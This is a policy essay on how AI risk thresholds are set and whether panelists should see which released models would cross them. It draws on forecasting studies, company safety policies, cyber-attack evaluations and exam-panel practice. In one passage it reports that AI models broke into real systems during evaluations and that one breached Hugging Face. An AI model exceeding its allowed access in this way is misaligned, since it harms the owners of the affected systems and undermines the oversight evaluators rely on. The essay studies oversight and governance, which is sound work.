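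Anthropic gave competition as its main reason for rewriting the policy. The new version still describes thresholds, but what Anthropic promises to do about them now depends partly on other companies' models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that Anthropic would no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one. If Anthropic has a significant lead, the policy commits it to delaying a highly capable model until it has a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained.

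In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi accepted that announcing the change was better than silently breaking the promise, but argued that Anthropic had gone back on commitments people had relied on. In a second post, thezvi called the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can revise it at any time. This criticism applies whatever Anthropic's motive was. An exam panel's cut score goes to a separate board, but a developer that writes the threshold, tests the model and can change the wording has to be trusted at each step.

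### Forecasts of risk before and after a model crossed

The closest thing to an experiment comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), it asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the annual risk, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that would kill more than 100,000 people. It then asked how that risk would change if language models reached certain abilities.

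The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year. The figure rose to 1.5% if models had gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory problems. Most of the experts thought models would not match such a team until after 2030. Tests then indicated that OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had already done so.

The experts had thus judged how dangerous an ability would be while believing it was years away. An expert who learned of o3's result could raise their forecast towards 1.5%, though perhaps not all the way, since that figure assumed other abilities as well. Or they could decide that the ability was less dangerous than they had thought, much as a panelist might lower a cut score after seeing how many people it would fail.

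There could be good reasons to do that. Experts might realise from what o3 can do that the test measures less of the relevant skill than they had assumed. The absence of an epidemic since its release would be a very weak reason. A year without an epidemic has a probability of 98.5% if the annual risk is 1.5%, and 99.7% if it is 0.3%. Such a year is only about 1.01 times as likely under the lower risk, so it hardly helps experts choose between the two estimates.

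The institute has also given forecasters real results. In August 2025 a group called Active Site told it about a randomised trial of whether language models helped novices with molecular biology lab work. The institute collected predictions of the outcome and forecasts of how different outcomes would change the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that the range of risk forecasts narrowed notably once respondents had seen both the trial's results and each other's forecasts.

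As in many exam panels, respondents received the results and their colleagues' views together, so it is unclear which caused the narrowing. The trial randomly assigned the novices to different conditions, but not the forecasters.

### Benchmark tasks as steps on a scale

Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, asked experts to link performance on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks for testing AI, to the probabilities in a model of cyber risk. They hope the results can be used to roughly estimate the risk from a future AI model based on its Cybench score. They call the work a preliminary demonstration and suggest trying more participants, longer discussion and additional rounds of estimates.

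*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a similar approach in more detail. Each expert first works alone to give a best guess and a confidence interval. The experts then discuss these estimates as a group and estimate again, and the organisers combine the second set. The feedback between rounds is therefore colleagues' judgments and the group discussion, as in the first break of many exam panels. The procedure is meant to reduce overconfidence. Its four steps don't include a separate stage for showing experts which existing models can do the tasks.

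The tasks work a little like the items in a Bookmark booklet. Each of the five tasks represents a level of ability, and experts estimate how the parts of the risk model would change if an AI system could do that task. A risk model with 30 parameters would require 150 estimates from each expert in the first round and another 150 in the second. The organisers spread the rounds over a longer period and let experts respond in their own time, which also gives them more time to look up how current AI models perform.

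Experts may already know what released models can do, since developers advertise their benchmark scores. Someone who knows that these models can do the third task has, in effect, seen impact data for a threshold set at that task. To measure the influence of that knowledge, researchers would have to ask experts about unfamiliar tasks and give only some of them the models' results.

No published study appears to have randomly assigned people setting an AI threshold to see, or not to see, how existing models performed. In the biological risk study, for example, the organisers could have told a random half of the experts about o3's result before asking how much risk the ability would add, then compared the two halves' answers.

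## Whether AI threshold-setters should know which models would cross the line

There is no experiment on AI thresholds, so the answer has to come from arguments, a few documented episodes and evidence from exam panels. Together these favour showing panelists a list of existing models, but only after each panelist has privately written down a threshold.

### What a named model can reveal

A badly worded threshold can go unnoticed until a real model falls on the wrong side of it. Until May 2026, Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons covered models that could "significantly help" certain attackers. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote in its April documentation for Claude Opus 4.7 that this wording, taken at face value, already fitted Opus 4.7 and many other models. Anthropic called this a very literal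 reading that missed the risks its policy was about, and said it would probably revise the text, which it did in May.

If the drafters had checked the wording against existing models, they might have found the problem before publishing it. But a company that finds models it considers harmless above its threshold may have written a poor threshold, or it may have grown used to a dangerous ability. Outsiders can tell which only if the company described the danger beforehand, separately from the threshold.

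The claim that exam panelists have a right to know the impact of their recommendations suggests that panelists setting AI thresholds should also know which companies they would burden. Two models released in April 2026 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in two of ten runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in six. OpenAI treated its model as High in cybersecurity and added safeguards. Anthropic's policy had no hacking threshold, so the stronger result triggered nothing under it. Anterola and colleagues propose a shared threshold that both models would have crossed. A panel that adopted it would impose a duty on Anthropic that the company's own policy did not, and should know that before voting.

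Some thresholds are defined relative to existing models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, defines frontier AI as systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. Anyone who applies that definition has to know what the best systems can do.

Withholding the list would also achieve less than in an exam panel, because developers publish much of it. Anthropic states on its website that Claude Opus 5.5 doesn't reach its higher thresholds for weapons or autonomy. According to FutureSearch, a forecasting company, Google's documentation for Gemini 4 Argon lists both of its thresholds for automated AI research as not reached. Panelists who follow the field will remember some of these results. Others will be badly out of date, like the biology experts who didn't expect models to reach a certain level until after 2030, though OpenAI's o3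 already had. An official list would at least give everyone the same facts.

### How the list can distort the line

If panelists know which models would cross the line, the most obvious danger is that they will draw it just above current models, so that nobody has to act yet. The evidence for this is circumstantial. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026 as its models approached or crossed the thresholds in it. The people rewriting it almost certainly knew which models those were. However, OpenAI described the wider changes as a tightening of its standards, and nothing in the article suggests that it planned to raise a threshold to keep a model below it.

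Threshold-setters who know the models can also draw a stricter line. Anterola and colleagues set their lowest cyber threshold at the point where a model first completes the simulated attack, partly because no model had done so before 2026. The two strongest models in their table crossed that threshold. None of the four authors lists a developer as an employer, so they had less reason than a company would to spare either model.

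Other panelists may have a stake in a particular model. An employee or investor who sees the list knows how far the line must move to exempt the company's product, and a competitor can see what it would take to cover it. This is also an inference, but developers do rely on insiders for related judgments. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic based its finding on Claude Opus 4.6 mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, because the model had maxed out most of the relevant tests. Those employees were comparing a model with an existing line, but they would have the same interest when drawing a new one.

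A familiar model may also make a dangerous ability seem normal. Several sources discuss a version of this problem as marginal risk, the risk a new model adds to some baseline. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) defends comparison with existing models. A model that anyone can download adds little risk if it only offers what is already cheap and accessible elsewhere, and evaluators can't know that without looking at the alternatives.

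*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that such comparisons can be useful but calls it a "slippery slope" to make downloadable releases depend on them. A developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it, although it can withdraw one that it hosts. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that if the baseline keeps shifting, total risk may rise unnoticed. If each of ten successive models is 10% riskier than the one before, the last is 2.6 times as risky as the starting point.

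*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) adds that it is unclear whose systems belong in the baseline. If companies could include the systems they expect competitors to release, each might behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

These are mainly objections to a moving baseline, and a panel can see current models without using them as the baseline. OpenAI's lower biological threshold compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's policy suggests comparing with the best models of 2023. Even with a fixed baseline year, panelists who use a model every day may find it hard to believe that it belongs above any threshold.

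Comparing a new model with an existing one can also pass on mistakes. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 posed no more chemical or biological risk than Claude Mythos 5, and gave it the same protections as an earlier model. The comparison saves work if the company assessed Mythos 5 correctly, but otherwise it carries the error over to the assessment of Opus 5.

### The argument from a harmless year

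A panelist who sees a released model above the proposed line may object that the line must be too low, because the model has been in use for a year and nothing terrible has happened. The strength of this objection depends on how likely a harmless year would have been if the line were right.

Suppose the panel starts at even odds that the line is right, meaning that models above it are dangerous enough to justify the safeguards. Suppose also that if the line is too low, a harmless year is certain. This second assumption favours the objection, since any doubt about it would make a harmless year weaker evidence. Bayes' rule then gives:

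P(line is right, given a harmless year) = q / (q + 1)

Here q is the chance of a harmless year if the line is right. If q is 90%, a harmless year lowers the probability that the line is right from 50% to about 47%, which is little reason to move it. If q is 20%, the probability falls to about 17%, and the objection is strong.

These numbers are invented. In practice the panel has to estimate q, which depends on the model's safeguards, how long attackers have had access to it, and whether anyone would have detected the harm. The table shows the effect of time and detection.

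| If the line is right | Chance of no reported harm | Probability that the line is right, afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of harm in a year, always detected | 90% | 47% |
| The same risk, but the model came out three months ago | 97% | 49% |
| 80% chance of harm in a year, always detected | 20% | 17% |
| 80% chance of harm in a year, detected a quarter of the time | 80% | 44% |

Safeguards matter most when the model already has the ones that the line would require. If they cut the chance of harm from 80% to 10%, the first row of the table applies, even though the model's ability alone would put it in the third. The harmless year may then mean that the safeguards are working, so it would be a poor reason to stop requiring them.

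The panel also can't assume that the safeguards were in place. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that it had failed for eleven months to notice a gap in one of its classifiers, which are programs that screen for dangerous use. If attackers could have exploited such a gap, the months without incident are slightly stronger evidence about the model's ability than they would have been with full protection. But the panel can adjust for the gap only if it knows about it.

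Developers replace their models every few months, but if the annual chance of harm is a steady 10%, it would take about 15 harmless years in a row to lower the panel's confidence to 17%. Counting each model released in the same year as a separate harmless year wouldn't help, because the models face the same attackers and often share safeguards.

A company can fail to detect incidents involving its own models. After OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Anthropic reported evidence that its own models had broken into real systems during evaluations, according to Free Press Journal. Anthropic later raised its assessment of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned models from very low to low, citing recent incident disclosures. A panel that had relied on the absence of known incidents would have had to reconsider its judgment.

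So the objection is more useful for cyberattacks than for biological attacks. Cyberattacks happen constantly, so if a model made ordinary attacks much more successful, victims and insurers might notice within a year. As Anterola and colleagues point out, sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that nobody can check risk estimates against past attacks. A year without one is therefore hardly evidence, as the epidemic forecasts showed.

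Direct tests of what a model adds are usually better evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its forecasters about a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks related to reconstructing a virus. The median forecaster expected 27% of those with access to language models to complete the three core tasks, and 12% of those with only the internet. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%. Someone who had set a low threshold because they expected models to help novices that much would have a sound reason to raise it. The evidence is still limited, because only about four people with model access and five without it completed the tasks, and the models dated from mid-2025.

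### Four ways to handle the list

Organisers can tell panelists from the start which models would cross the line, never tell them, show the results without the models' names, or wait until each panelist has privately set a line. The gains and losses in the table are inferences from the arguments above and from exam panels.

| Procedure | Main gain | Main loss |
|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure from the start | Panelists have the most time to find bad wording | Nobody knows what line they would have drawn without the list |
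| No disclosure | The organisers' list can't pull the line towards current products | Bad wording may survive, and panelists rely on what they remember |
| Anonymised models | Panelists can test the wording without seeing whose product it affects | Many models are easy to identify |
| Disclosure after a private line | The panel can correct mistakes, and outsiders can see how far the line moved | The first line is only as independent as the panelists' ignorance of the scores |

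Anonymity is a poor compromise for AI, because anyone who has read the published results will recognise a model that completed the 32-step attack in six of ten runs. Blurring the scores would remove the detail panelists need for models close to the line. Panelists also need to know whether people can download a model and what safeguards it has, and each of those facts makes the model easier to identify. Anonymity would work better for unreleased models, whose results aren't public. Developers might share those results more willingly if the panel didn't learn whose they were.

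It makes sense to give the small group drafting the wording a full list of the models that would cross the line, since the group's job is to find mistakes. For the panel that decides where the line goes, it is better to disclose the list after members have made private judgments. This keeps nearly all of the list's value for finding mistakes and leaves a record of what the list changed.

### Setting a line before and after seeing the models

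The procedure would start with a written description of the harm, covering who would do what to whom and the baseline year for comparison. Anterola and colleagues calculate expected harm as the number of attempts, times the chance that each succeeds, times the damage per success. If criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed and each success costs $5 million, the expected harm is $100 million. A model that raises the success rate to 6% adds $200 million. These figures are invented, but to write down real ones, panelists would have to say which part of the harm they expect AI to change. It is well-established practice for exam panels to use descriptions of each performance level in the same way, though the experiments on feedback didn't test this.

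Each panelist then privately sets a line that fits the description. For example, each of nine panelists might decide how many of ten runs of the simulated network attack a model must complete before safeguards begin. Panelists would also write down which models they think are already above their line, so the organisers know how independent the first line is. Like the Forecasting Research Institute's respondents, panelists could say in advance how particular results would affect their judgment, such as what they would do if three existing models turned out to be above the line. A panelist who had said they would do nothing would then have to explain any change to their line.

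Next, the panelists discuss their reasons. Organisers have reason to control this discussion, because exam research shows that discussion reliably brings panelists closer together but often doesn't correct their errors. Panelists could explain why they chose a high or low line without announcing the number, as OCR's chair asked. They should then privately record a line again before seeing the list of models, so that organisers can separate the effect of the discussion from the effect of the list. In the example, suppose the median line after discussion is four runs out of ten.

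The organisers now reveal the models and the uncertainty in each result. The completions in the table come from Anterola and colleagues. The intervals are calculated from those completions by the standard exact method, and show which true success rates fit the observed runs. As before, a model is clearly above or below a line only if its whole interval is.

| Model | Complete attacks | 95% interval | Line at 40% | Line at 20% |
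|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 of 15 | 0 to 22% | Below | Too close to call (below) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0 to 31% | Below | Too close to call (below) |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | 3 to 56% | Too close to call (below) | Too close to call |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 | 26 to 88% | Too close to call (above) | Above |

Ten runs are too few to estimate a model's success rate precisely. Anterola and colleagues list Opus 4.6's success rate as under 5%, but a model that succeeds 30% of the time would still fail all ten runs in about one of every 35 sets of ten. In an earlier report, Mythos Preview completed three of ten runs, which would have put its estimate below the 40% line instead of above it.

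Their own threshold has a related weakness. It was meant to stop a single lucky run from deciding the result, but one is enough. The threshold applies when the lower end of the exact interval is above zero, and one completion always puts it there, however many runs there are. A model with a true success rate of 5% would cross the threshold 40% of the time in ten runs and 79% of the time in thirty. Panelists should therefore see the number of runs next to the result. They should also see the computing budget, because models completed more of the attack when the testers let them process more text, and the testers found no point at which the gains stopped.

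Panelists then revise privately and give a reason for each change. In the example, several panelists might lower their line because they hadn't realised how much a larger budget would help, and the median might fall to two runs out of ten. That change corrects a misunderstanding of the test. Another panelist might raise the line because the current one would restrict a model that hospitals use, which is a policy judgment. Anyone who cites a year without harm as a reason should have to estimate how likely such a year would have been if the line were right.

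The experiments with false data are a warning about this step, because exam panelists often moved towards the figures they were shown, whether or not the figures were accurate. Organisers could check for the same habit in a rehearsal. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes such a check on one cybersecurity expert, who had to estimate twelve probabilities. The organisers falsified three of the estimates they sent him, along with the supporting reasons. A rehearsal with a whole panel would show how much it differs from the medical panels in following false figures.

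The organisers could publish the line panelists set before learning which models would cross it, the final line, and the reasons for any difference. NAEP's two-step procedure is a partial precedent. No one has tested whether publishing this would discourage panelists from moving the line to protect a product.

Finally, a body that neither built the models nor sat on the panel adopts one of the lines, chooses a different one and explains why, or returns the question to the panel. Exam cut scores, too, are normally adopted by a separate body. Oklahoma's commission approved cut scores that it later reversed, which suggests that the body should see the models and both lines before its first vote.

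The Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up survey is the closest thing to a trial of the central steps. Three months after giving their first forecasts, 65 of the 77 respondents learned the laboratory results and answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate for all 65 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This shows that experts will make a private judgment, look at real results and reconsider, and that many will keep their first answer. It doesn't show that judging before seeing the results improved their judgment, since no comparison group saw the results from the start. The respondents were also estimating a risk rather than setting a threshold, and none had a product at stake.

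### Where the procedure breaks down

If panelists already know the models' scores, they don't set the first line blind, and the difference between the first and second lines understates how much the scores influenced them. Asking panelists what they know reveals some of this prior knowledge. Using a new test would help more, if the organisers withheld its results until the panel had set its first line.

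The list can also leave out what the threshold measures. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic announced on November 10, 2026, that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had said that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, didn't appear to meet the threshold. A panel that saw only a list of released models might have concluded that the threshold had not been met.

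For a threshold like this, panelists would need the company's forecasts and its record of progress, but even those might not settle the matter. METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, against a threshold of 2, and most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed it by mid-July. The public can't check the later decision, because Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from passing on its forecasts for future models.

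The procedure is weakest when one developer holds every role. Under an earlier version of Anthropic's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on whether a model was far enough from a threshold, then shared it with the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. If the same people also write the threshold and can revise it, a private first judgment gives very little protection, because they can reword the threshold and start again when they dislike the result. Such a developer could still deposit the first version of its threshold, with the description of the harm, with an outside body before testing the next model. It could change the threshold later, but it couldn't hide that it had done so after seeing the model's results.
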